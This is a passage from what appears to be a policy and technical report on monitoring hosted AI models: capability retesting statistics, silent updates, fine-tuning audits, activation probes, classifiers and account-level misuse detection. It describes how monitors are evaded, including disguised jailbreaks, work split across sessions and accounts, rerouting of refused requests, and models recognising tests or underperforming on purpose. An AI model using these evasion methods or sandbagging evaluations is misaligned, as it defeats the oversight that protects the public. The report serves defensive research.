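Here p₀ is 0.25 and p₁ is 0.35. The bell curve gives z_α = 2.326 for the 1% false-positive rate and z_β = 1.282 for the 90% power. The terms in the inner brackets add up to about 1.619. Dividing this by 0.1 and squaring the result gives 262 questions. The tester raises an alarm at about 82 correct answers, or 31%.

With only 50 questions and the same false-positive rate, the tester would miss the rise to 35% about three times in four. Smaller changes take more questions to detect, about 1,017 for a rise from 25% to 30%.

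These figures treat 25% as a known starting point. If the baseline is an estimate from a test, chance affects both scores, and detecting the same ten-point rise takes about 545 questions for each version. The formula also assumes the questions are independent. Twenty questions about one microbe provide less information than twenty about different ones, because a model that has recovered one fact may get several questions about that microbe right.

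### False alarms over a year

Even with a 1% false-positive rate, the chance of a false alarm grows as the test is repeated. If the provider runs the 262-question test every week with fresh questions, an unchanged model has a 99% chance of passing each time. Its chance of passing all 52 tests in a year is 0.99⁵², or about 59%, so there is a 41% chance of at least one false alarm. After a few false alarms, staff may stop taking alarms seriously.

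The provider can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before a weekly test raises an alarm, but each test then needs more questions to keep the same statistical power. The provider can also run a second test with new questions after each alarm, and act only if both tests agree. An unchanged model rarely triggers the second test, so this adds few questions on average.

| Weekly procedure | Average questions per week, unchanged model | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Chance of catching a rise to 35% in the first week |
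|---|---|---|---|
| One test, 1% false-positive rate | 262 | 41% | 90% |
| One stricter test, about 0.02% | 462 | 1% | 90% |
| Confirming test at 1% | 265 | 0.5% | 81% |
| Confirming test at 5% | 265 | 2.6% | 87% |

The looser confirming test is probably the best tradeoff, because it cuts the yearly risk of a false alarm from 41% to 2.6% and lowers power by only three percentage points.

Sequential tests use fewer questions on average because the tester can stop early. The tester keeps a running number that starts at 1. Each correct answer multiplies it by 0.35/0.25, or 1.4, because a model with 35% accuracy is 1.4 times as likely to answer correctly as one that is guessing, with 25% accuracy. Each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.65/0.75, or about 0.87. The tester raises an alarm if the number reaches 90 and passes the model if it falls to about 0.1. These limits give roughly the same 1%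 false-alarm rate and 90% detection rate as before, but the test takes only about 96 questions on average for an unchanged model and about 154 for a model with 35% accuracy.

If the tester starts again from 1 every week, however, the false alarms still add up. The tester can instead carry the number over from week to week, resetting it to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With an alarm limit of about 136,000, false alarms on an unchanged model come at least 136,000 questions apart on average, or ten years at 262 questions a week. After a real rise to 35%, the alarm goes off in about 480 questions, or a little under two weeks.

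Two weeks is a long time if the capability is already in use, so the running number is better suited to finding unreported changes. A planned update should have to pass a complete test before release.

All of these calculations assume new questions for each test, so a weekly test of 262 questions uses more than 13,000 a year. Reusing the same set requires far fewer questions, but an unlucky choice of questions then distorts every result in the same way. The questions can also leak into training data, after which a high score may reflect only memorised answers.

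### What a score misses

A model's multiple-choice score can rise without a usable capability returning. In one experiment on two unlearned models, a researcher changed the models' internal activity to bring back hazardous biology knowledge, then read their explanations for answers that had switched from wrong to right. Only 40% of the explanations in one model and 47% in the other supported the correct answer. Many of the rest contradicted it or made little sense.

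Those figures understate the recovery somewhat. On questions the models had answered correctly all along, only 60% to 63% of their explanations supported the answer, so unlearning had probably damaged their writing in general. The samples were also small. Still, the result is a good reason to ask for written answers in the confirming test and have specialists grade them. The first test can use multiple-choice questions, which take less work, because a false alarm at that stage does little harm.

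A general-knowledge test also helps the provider avoid misreading why a model's hazardous-knowledge score rose. In the same series of experiments, fine-tuning on school mathematics raised another unlearned model's score on hazardous biology by 27.7 percentage points. Its general-knowledge score rose by 29.8 points, which suggests that the training had mostly repaired a broken model. The provider should still investigate such a case, because a repaired model may be dangerous too.

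A score can also be too low because the model recognises the style of the test and answers more cautiously than it would for a customer, or deliberately does badly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes no guarantees about some future risks partly because models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Testing more often doesn't help if the model recognises the test each time.

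Testers can make their questions look more like ordinary requests and compare the answers with what the model does in real use. The fine-tuning test helps here too. A score well below 25% is also suspicious, because a model can do reliably worse than guessing only if it has some way of telling which answers are right. None of these checks rules out a model that deliberately scores at chance level.

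### Undisclosed updates

A provider's own testers can respond to a change only if someone tells them about it, and outsiders depend on what the provider publishes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined how much nine companies disclose about changes to the models they serve. It defines a silent update as one that materially affects what users experience and that the provider does not disclose. A provider can make such an update without changing the model's weights, for example by replacing a safety classifier or sending requests to a different model.

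One study scored nine companies on up to 29 questions each, using public documents and the access that any customer has. Eight publish a log of changes, but only two use it to flag changes that affect safety. Six document that they repeat their safety evaluations for major releases. Only Anthropic identifies the exact version it evaluated by a name that customers can request, but some of its dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal versions. None of the companies gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model they are using is the one in the published evaluation.

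A model can change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in 19 months. It listed the releases in its public notes, but software that requested "deepseek-chat" would have received a different model after each one. Abraham and Bucknall also looked at seven companies that run other developers' models. Compression can undo some kinds of unlearning, but only one of the seven disclosed how far it had compressed each model.

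These results measure disclosure, not how many silent updates took place. A company could test every change thoroughly and still score badly because it publishes little. One person assigned the scores, and a co-author then checked the evidence behind them.

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with specific triggers. A provider would repeat its full evaluation after a large shift in test scores or refusals, or when a new dangerous capability appeared. If the model's general behaviour drifted past a set limit, the provider would update its documentation. It would also have to log and disclose any change to components around the model, such as classifiers, tools and standing instructions.

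The first trigger's weakness is that somebody must already have tested the model to know that its scores have shifted. Detecting a component change requires no test, because the provider knows when it replaces a classifier or adds a tool. To catch reacquisition, it would therefore make sense to go further than the proposal and run a short capability test after every logged change. Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers could tune their models to any fixed set of test questions, and suggest rotating the questions or keeping some private.

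### What the EU code and company frameworks require

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that covers testing. Companies that sign the code must keep assessing a model throughout its life, running lighter tests at trigger points that they choose and justify. The triggers can be dates, amounts of computation, or changes in who can use the model and with which tools.

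Signatories also report on each model to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules. They must update the report if they have good reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because further training or a new tool has materially changed what it can do. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish a full new risk assessment before releasing it.

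For its most capable models, a company must send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as at least as safe as one already assessed. A company can only be confident that capabilities haven't changed if it has tested them, so relying on the first exception still requires some regular testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding access to a model or recalling it, apply from 2 August 2026.

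Company frameworks leave more room for judgement. OpenAI has committed to deciding every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models, with nearly the same exceptions as the code. It also says it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for instance when it releases an updated model, but this wording doesn't require it to.

Google checks versions of a model for significant changes in capability after a round of post-training. It bases this check on the model's size, origins and scores on general tests, and may add a lighter version of its tests for dangerous capabilities. It fully reassesses the model only if the model has gained meaningful abilities and Google believes the gain could undermine its earlier case for safety. This design should work well for a model that has become more capable overall. It is less suited to detecting the return of a dangerous capability,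 because fine-tuning can restore hazardous knowledge while general scores stay flat or fall slightly, in which case only the optional tests would reveal the problem.

Anthropic used to run full tests on a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in methods, or after six months of fine-tuning, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now commits to a report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. These reports cover safeguards and threats as well as capabilities, so they are well suited to assessing whether a capability has become accessible again. But even three months between reports is a long time for a restored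 capability to go unnoticed.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies and finds that nine address how often to test models.

A customer who modifies someone else's model may have no duties under EU rules. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) discusses a Commission guideline that uses one-third of a model's original training compute as the threshold for a substantial modification. It cites legal scholars who object that changes using far less compute can alter a model's behaviour considerably. The relearning experiments support that objection, since even the 10,000-step run on filtered models used only about 1/600 of that threshold.

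### Models that learn during use

Repeated testing relies on a model staying the same between tests. For most current models this is roughly true of the weights, because the provider freezes them before release and changes them only in separate updates. Some systems can remember earlier conversations, but only by storing text and rereading it later. A system with continual learning would change its own weights as people used it.

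Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from its users. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it gradually gets better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses a request, and most turn out to have good reasons, so it learns to refuse less. After six months, the results of the capability and refusal tests run before release no longer apply to the system, even though nobody has attacked it. When the essay appeared in January, leading models did not yet learn in this way at scale.

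The choice of baseline matters even more for such a system. Suppose its score on hazardous questions rises by half a percentage point every week. A tester who compares each week's version with the previous one would almost never see a significant difference, yet after 20 weeks the score would have risen from 25% to 35%. The tester therefore has to compare each version with the one the provider originally approved. The running number described above also suits this case because it accumulates evidence from week to week.

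If a system learns from every conversation, testing may teach it to pass the tests without making it any safer. Testers can avoid this by testing a frozen copy, as long as nothing from the test gets back into the live system.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests setting a limit on how far a system may drift from its evaluated state, and evaluating it again whenever it passes that limit. It also suggests logging what the system learns, and separating the parts that hold its safety training from the parts that keep changing. Another idea is to check after each batch of updates whether the internal features behind refusals are still intact, which could reveal damage before it affects behaviour. Mature tools for this don't exist yet. Until they do, the provider of a system that keeps learning could schedule tests by the number of updates as well as the number of days, and pause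 the learning whenever a test is overdue.

### Fine-tuning services

Each fine-tuning job that a customer runs gives the provider another model to test. The provider can screen the training data before the job starts, test the finished model before the customer can use it, and monitor requests afterwards. Screening examples one at a time can miss a harmful data set, because examples that look harmless individually can have a harmful effect together.

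Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tried having an AI agent do the whole audit of a fine-tuning job. The agent could read the training data, question the model as it was before and after fine-tuning, run a standard set of 330 harmful requests, and adapt those requests to patterns it had found in the data. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers used five harmless data sets and eight kinds of attack from earlier studies, all of which got past ordinary content screening. They audited each of the 13 resulting models 20 times with every combination of tools.

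The table gives the share of audits of malicious jobs that the agent flagged. Each column allows a different false-positive rate on the harmless jobs.

| What the auditor could use | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
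| Training data, both models and adapted requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Ten audits reviewed by a further agent, with training data and both models | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The standard requests did poorly on their own because some of the altered models behaved normally unless prompted in the way they had been trained to respond to. Reading the data helped the agent work out what to ask. Combining several audits helped most when the researchers allowed no false positives, probably because a single agent sometimes fixated on a misleading example.

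The false-positive rates are less certain than they look in the table. For each combination of tools, they rest on 100 audits of only five harmless models, so 1% means a single audit. A real service would receive a far greater variety of jobs. The detection rate also varied by attack, and an attacker who knew which kinds the agent tended to miss would choose one of those. Egler and colleagues conclude that attackers could still often evade the agent.

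Even if the false-positive rate really were 1%, it would create a lot of work. If a service handled 10,000 jobs, ten of them malicious, then at the rates for all tools the agent would flag about six of the malicious jobs and 100 of the harmless ones. Only about one flag in 19 would be correct. That might be acceptable if a person then looks more closely at the flagged jobs, but it would be a poor basis for banning customers automatically.

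Egler and colleagues counted some flags as false positives because the customer had no bad intent, but those flags were arguably correct. For example, after training on a harmless data set that taught it a language with little written material, the model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. Intent matters when a provider decides how to treat the customer, but a model that no longer reliably refuses such requests needs repair whatever the customer intended.

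The audit mainly looked for harmful answers and did not measure whether fine-tuning had restored knowledge that a developer had removed. A provider that relies on unlearning would have to add a test of hazardous skills, comparing each customer's model with the model it was fine-tuned from. With 1,000 new models a week, a test with a 1% false-positive rate would produce about ten false alarms a week. Running a second test, with a 5% false-positive rate, on the flagged models would reduce that to about one every two weeks, few enough for a person to investigate each one.

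## Watching how hosted models are used

A hosted model can pass every capability test and still give someone dangerous help, because a new jailbreak or account restores access without changing the model. To detect this, the provider has to examine what people ask and how the model answers. Providers usually run fast checks on all traffic and slower checks on whatever the fast ones flag.

| Layer | What it examines | When it works | Cost | Typical failure |
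|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The model's activations | During the conversation | Close to zero | Misses attacks unlike its training examples |
| Classifier | The text of requests and answers | During the conversation | 23% extra computing in an early version, far less now | Misses disguised requests and blocks legitimate research |
| Offline review | Stored conversations | Hours to months later | Storage, and computing for the review | Comes too late to stop an answer, and needs records |
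| Account-level analysis | Many sessions together | Once enough sessions have built up | Storage, and a greater intrusion into customers' privacy | Misses work spread over accounts that nobody has linked |
| Human investigation | All of the above, plus outside information | Often days or weeks later | Skilled staff | Can follow up only a small number of leads |

### Probes on the model's internal activity

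A probe is a very small classifier that takes the model's activations as its input and returns a score for how likely the exchange is to be harmful. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here, a is the list of activations at the current token, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1.

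A probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has to compute anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, gives figures for an open-weight model with 27 billion weights. A probe on all the model's layers takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards, takes about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

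A probe can score an answer while the model is still writing it, so the provider can stop the answer partway. Scoring partial answers makes training harder, because the labels apply to whole exchanges and most harmful exchanges begin harmlessly. A probe trained to give every token the same label would learn to score ordinary openings as half-dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues gave most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not set off an alarm. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break Anthropic's safeguards, the probe did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

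Probes can fail badly when real traffic differs from their training data. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, because a few harmful lines hardly moved the average. Using the highest score instead fixes that but causes false alarms, because a long prompt has more scores that could be wrongly high. One such probe flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. As a compromise, the researchers averaged scores over windows of ten tokens and used the highest-scoring window. They compared this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to act as a classifier.

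| Traffic | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | Wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless questions about security | Wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless long prompts | Wrongly flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts | Missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
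| Attacks reworded by another AI model | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Using it for the clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Neither did much to stop attackers who adapt, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of such attacks. They set the probe's alarm threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack, because harmful requests are rare.

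A probe also depends on the model version it was trained on. Fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so an update that restores a dangerous capability could make the probe less accurate too. The provider should therefore retest the probe whenever it tests the model.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced Anthropic's best-known safeguard of this type. The classifiers are trained on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow and block. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the original system increased the computation needed by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

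The early systems used one classifier for the request and another for the answer. Attackers got past both by hiding the request in harmless material and having the model reply in disguised language that made sense only alongside the request. Anthropic's next design, an exchange classifier, checks the answer together with the request. These attacks also make the model less accurate. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another.

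Anthropic had people try to break four successive systems by getting them to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It counted a vulnerability as high-risk if one method got answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost, first system = 100 | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
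|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

In the last system, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. Over about 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets the model to answer all eight questions in the required detail.

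The savings in computing are much better established than the gain in security. At the first system's rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The questions and rewards also changed between rounds. Expert attackers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

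The emphasis on universal jailbreaks reflects an assumption that misuse requires repeated help from a model. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a trick that works once would be of little use. Anthropic admits it is not sure of this. Someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help.

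Classifiers also block a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model, Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company later rewrote the classifier's rules, described harmless uses in more detail and retrained it. In tests, this cut diverted biology requests by about 85%. Fable 5 still diverts questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, along with some that are very probably harmless but close to the boundary. A customer who gets a weaker answer loses less than one who gets a refusal, so the provider can use a more sensitive classifier. The drawback is that a customer with bad intentions also gets the weaker answer instead of a refusal.

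### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations, of which 10 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of harmful conversations and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It will flag nine or ten of the harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. In general, if h is the share of conversations that are harmful, c the share of those that the filter catches and f the false-positive rate, then

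share of flags that are correct = hc / (hc + (1 − h)f)

With these numbers, about one flag in 1,050 is correct. Audits of fine-tuning jobs also face this base-rate problem, but it is far worse here because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by a million to one. Anthropic's latest system refused 0.05% of real traffic. At that rate, it would refuse 5,000 conversations in this example, nearly all of them harmless.

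A second check on the flagged conversations helps a great deal. Suppose it catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| Stage | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 10 | 9,999,990 |
| Flagged by the first filter | 9.5 | about 10,000 |
| Flagged by both | 8.6 | about 100 |

When both filters are used, about one flag in 13 is correct. At ten minutes per conversation, staff could read everything flagged by both in about 18 hours, compared with almost 1,700 hours for what the first filter flags. But the average number of harmful conversations missed rises from 0.5 to about 1.4.

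The calculation assumes that the two filters make independent mistakes. If the same technical words tend to trigger both, the second will repeat many of the first one's errors. For example, if the second wrongly flags 30% of the harmless conversations that the first flagged, 3,000 false alarms remain instead of 100. This is a reason to combine different kinds of check. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a text classifier agreed less than those of two text classifiers. They also found that the probe and classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone.

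The right threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. Wrongly withholding 10,000 answers out of 10 million may be acceptable in order to stop nine dangerous ones, but not if each flag also closes an account.

A provider can also raise the share of flags that are correct, without changing the filter, by searching only where harmful conversations are more common. If it uses other evidence to identify a group in which one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, about half of the first filter's flags within that group will be correct.

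### Reviewing stored conversations

Offline review means running a classifier over conversations after they have ended. Nobody is waiting for an answer, so the provider can use a larger model and judge each conversation as a whole. After learning of a new jailbreak, staff can also search old records for earlier uses of it and find out whether anyone obtained dangerous help.

In 2025, Anthropic planned to use offline review to find jailbreaks in practice and measure how often people discover them. By the February *Risk Report*, it had lowered the method's priority because the results had not been "actionable enough". Part of the reason may be that these events are extremely rare, so staff searching for them mostly read false alarms.

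Two months later the company had an urgent use for it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) covers Anthropic's August disclosure that its bioweapon classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations for review.

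Anthropic went back to the raw transcripts and had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the users had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people whose job was to attack the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts of the deliberate attacks. They found a handful of conversations with both harmless and harmful applications, but no clearly concerning misuse.

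The review reduced 133 million exchanges to a set that a few people could read. But staff read only conversations the model had flagged, so they could not tell how many harmful ones it had missed. Checking a random sample of the others would hardly help. If reviewers read n randomly chosen conversations and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident only that the rate of harmful conversations is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than one conversation in a million is harmful, they would have to read about 3 million. A more practical method is to plant known harmful conversations in the records and count how many the review finds.

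The original failure happened because some traffic never reached the filter, so the filter's accuracy made no difference. Anthropic already sent identical test prompts through its own service and two cloud platforms to check that the classifiers blocked the same content on each. But this test finds gaps only on the platforms people think to include, and according to The Next Web, the February report had not treated the contractors' platforms as a risk.

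Offline review also needs records, which a provider doesn't have for customers with zero data retention. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic introduced a rule in 2026 to keep 30 days of data from users of its strongest models, and withdrew it less than three months later.

### Work split over many sessions

A person can split a harmful project into parts that each look ordinary. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on eight months of investigations, includes several examples. One user in Iran was building tools to spy on people inside the country. Claude refused nine out of ten of this user's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into small web-development tasks across later sessions. A group in Yemen developing guided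 rockets also split its work so that no single session revealed the purpose.

Suppose someone divides a project into 50 fragments, each with a 2% chance of triggering a flag. A provider that judges each session separately will almost always pass any given fragment. Taken together, the chance of at least one flag is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

A harmless customer with 50 sessions and a false-positive rate of 0.1% per session has a 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, chance of being flagged at least once. Adding up flags by account therefore reveals a difference between harmless and harmful customers that is invisible in any single session. Requiring two flags makes the difference clearer.

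| Rule for investigating an account | Person with 50 harmful fragments | Customer with 50 harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| At least one flag | 64% | 5% |
| At least two flags | 26% | 0.12% |

The base-rate problem applies to accounts too. If ten customers in a million are working on such projects, the one-flag rule picks out about six of them and 49,000 harmless customers. The two-flag rule picks out two or three of them and about 1,200 harmless customers. In reality the two-flag rule would pick out more harmless customers than this, because false alarms cluster in the same accounts. A microbiologist who sets off a biology classifier once will probably do so again the next day.

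Counting flags is therefore only a way to choose which accounts to examine. A person or a more capable model then has to consider what an account's sessions add up to. Evidence also builds up slowly. If each fragment has a 2% chance of being flagged, it takes 35 fragments before a first flag becomes more likely than not, and by then most of the project may be finished.

If one person splits a harmful task into parts and sends each from a different account, no account collects more than one flag. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) studies this problem in AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. A standard monitor scores each request using only the conversation it belongs to, so it generally works well for misuse within one conversation but misses tasks split this way. The paper proposes a monitor that carries information from one request to the next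 across the whole service. This makes splitting harder but doesn't rule it out. In tests for *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), attackers who split up their questions could still often defeat a monitor that looked for harmful patterns across separate conversations.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for customers with zero data retention judge each interaction separately, although some serious risks become visible only across several. OpenAI has begun testing a system that looks for patterns across related interactions without letting company staff read them.

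### Human investigation

Human reviewers can weigh evidence that a classifier does not have, such as who employs a customer or what the same person did on another service. Human review is also by far the slowest and most expensive layer of monitoring, so providers ration it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how this works for threats of violence. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it together with the surrounding messages and any pattern over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, act on it or escalate it. Only a limited subset of cases receives an in-depth investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the level of risk.

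According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, its investigators get leads from enforcement staff, partner organisations and public information as well as from classifiers, so the provider may find misuse that every automatic check has missed.

The number of cases is small compared with the traffic. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for a study of cyberattacks. The study included only accounts with enough detail to classify the attackers' techniques, so the total number banned for cyberattacks was higher, but still probably a tiny fraction of all accounts.

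### Five biological cases

Anthropic's September report describes five cases of biological research that could contribute to weapons development. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish such evidence from its own platform. The cases show what the layers catch and what they let through.

| Research | How it came to light | What the classifiers blocked | What got through |
|---|---|---|---|
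| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | A classifier blocked a grant application, and staff followed it up | All exchanges linked to the application | Software for a platform that gave researchers access to Claude, and later the editing of research documents |
| Adapting avian influenza to mammals | Not disclosed | This type of research on the stronger models | Weeks of planning, data analysis and editing on two of the weakest models |
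| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system | Not disclosed, but the logins shared infrastructure with accounts already banned | Nothing in the grant application | A complete grant application, written in about an hour on Opus 5 |
| A catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimise them | Not disclosed | Very little | Most of the work |
| Computer redesign of several toxins | Not disclosed | Very little | Most of the work, and progress reports that kept the toxins' identities vague |

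The chikungunya case came closest to what providers hope will happen. A classifier blocked the request in May 2026. Staff then investigated because the application described the work as civilian but placed it at a military research institute. They found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Its developers had added a feature that sent requests to another company's model if Claude would refuse them. The block worked as intended on Anthropic's service, but some of the platform's users could probably still get an answer elsewhere.

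Part of the work continued after the investigation. When Anthropic looked again, Claude was helping to edit documents from the same research. The documents now described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function. Claude had also written much of the code for rerouting refused requests, because the developers had presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

In the influenza case, the safeguards led the researcher to use weaker models, exchanging thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which lacked the newer models' strict biology classifiers. Anthropic estimates that they provided mostly clerical help, and much less than a stronger model could have given. That estimate depends on the company's view of what the older models can do. If fine-tuning or a better technique had brought out more capability in one of them, the researcher could have used it without facing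 a strict classifier. Providers therefore also need to retest the models they consider too weak to guard closely.

The other three cases exposed a limit that Anthropic had built into its biology classifier, which is meant to stop novices from getting the information needed to make known weapons with catastrophic potential. The orthopoxvirus application proposed to weaken a virus by removing a gene, a standard goal in vaccine research, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen a virus. The venom and toxin projects involved new molecules that might become medicines or poisons. A better detection rate would have made no difference to those two projects, because they fell outside what Anthropic had designed the classifier to block.

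Anthropic does not claim that the working scientists in these cases meant any harm, and for that reason it withholds their names, institutions and countries. It adds that researchers may not know the purpose of their own programme. Most of the thousands of staff in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed their work was basic or defensive research. People who state a harmful aim openly tend to be less sophisticated. Anthropic also says that the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

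The evidence itself has limits. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and doesn't say how many similar ones it examined and dismissed. The five detected cases also don't indicate how many went undetected.

Anthropic also searched by institution. It examined 30 days of activity associated with state institutions that it considers adversarial and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm. Narrowing the search to a group where concerning work is more common can find projects that no classifier would flag, including research of the kind in the last three cases. But it puts many legitimate scientists under scrutiny because of where they work, and it would miss a lone individual with no such connection.

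Anthropic concludes that classifiers alone cannot make this kind of research safe to support. They can't reliably identify a user's intent, so any setting that permits the beneficial work also permits some of the harmful work. Anthropic wants to add information about accounts and institutions, enough stored data to identify misuse, and trusted access for verified researchers. It has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it offers trusted access itself, but the orthopoxvirus application supports the point about intent. The cases are weaker evidence that knowing more about the customer would be enough to determine intent, because Anthropic had learned a good deal about the institutions or funding behind all five projects and still could not say what the research was for.

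## Limiting who can reach a capability

A provider that can't tell from a conversation what a user intends can still limit who has access to a capability. Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, developed this idea in 2022 and called it structured access. The developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model only through a service it controls, so it can offer safe capabilities widely and restrict dangerous ones. Shevlane added that the developer must stop users from getting around the limits by modifying or reverse-engineering the model.

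Limiting access helps with monitoring because the provider has fewer people to watch and knows more about each. It also lets the provider set different rules for different groups. If virologists can apply for separate access, the provider can block virology questions more strictly for everyone else without cutting off the researchers who need answers.

### What each limit adds

A regional block is the simplest limit. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that the company does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, for national security reasons. Users can hide their location by sending requests through a computer in another country, but the block still helps investigators. An account operating from China has broken the rules, so Anthropic can close it without proving a harmful purpose.

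Identity checks tie accounts to a person or company, so the provider can combine flags from several accounts when someone spreads a project across them. Anthropic can require proof of identity when it detects signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers the trouble, but it may miss an attacker whose accounts look ordinary.

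Usage caps limit how many requests an account can make. They can stop someone who needs many answers and has few accounts, but they work poorly against someone with thousands. In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in 45 days, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. If every account was active throughout, each averaged about 26 exchanges per day, which many programmers would exceed in a morning. A cap low enough to stop this would also stop many paying customers. A cap on sensitive topics alone would affect fewer people, but it depends on a classifier to recognise those topics.

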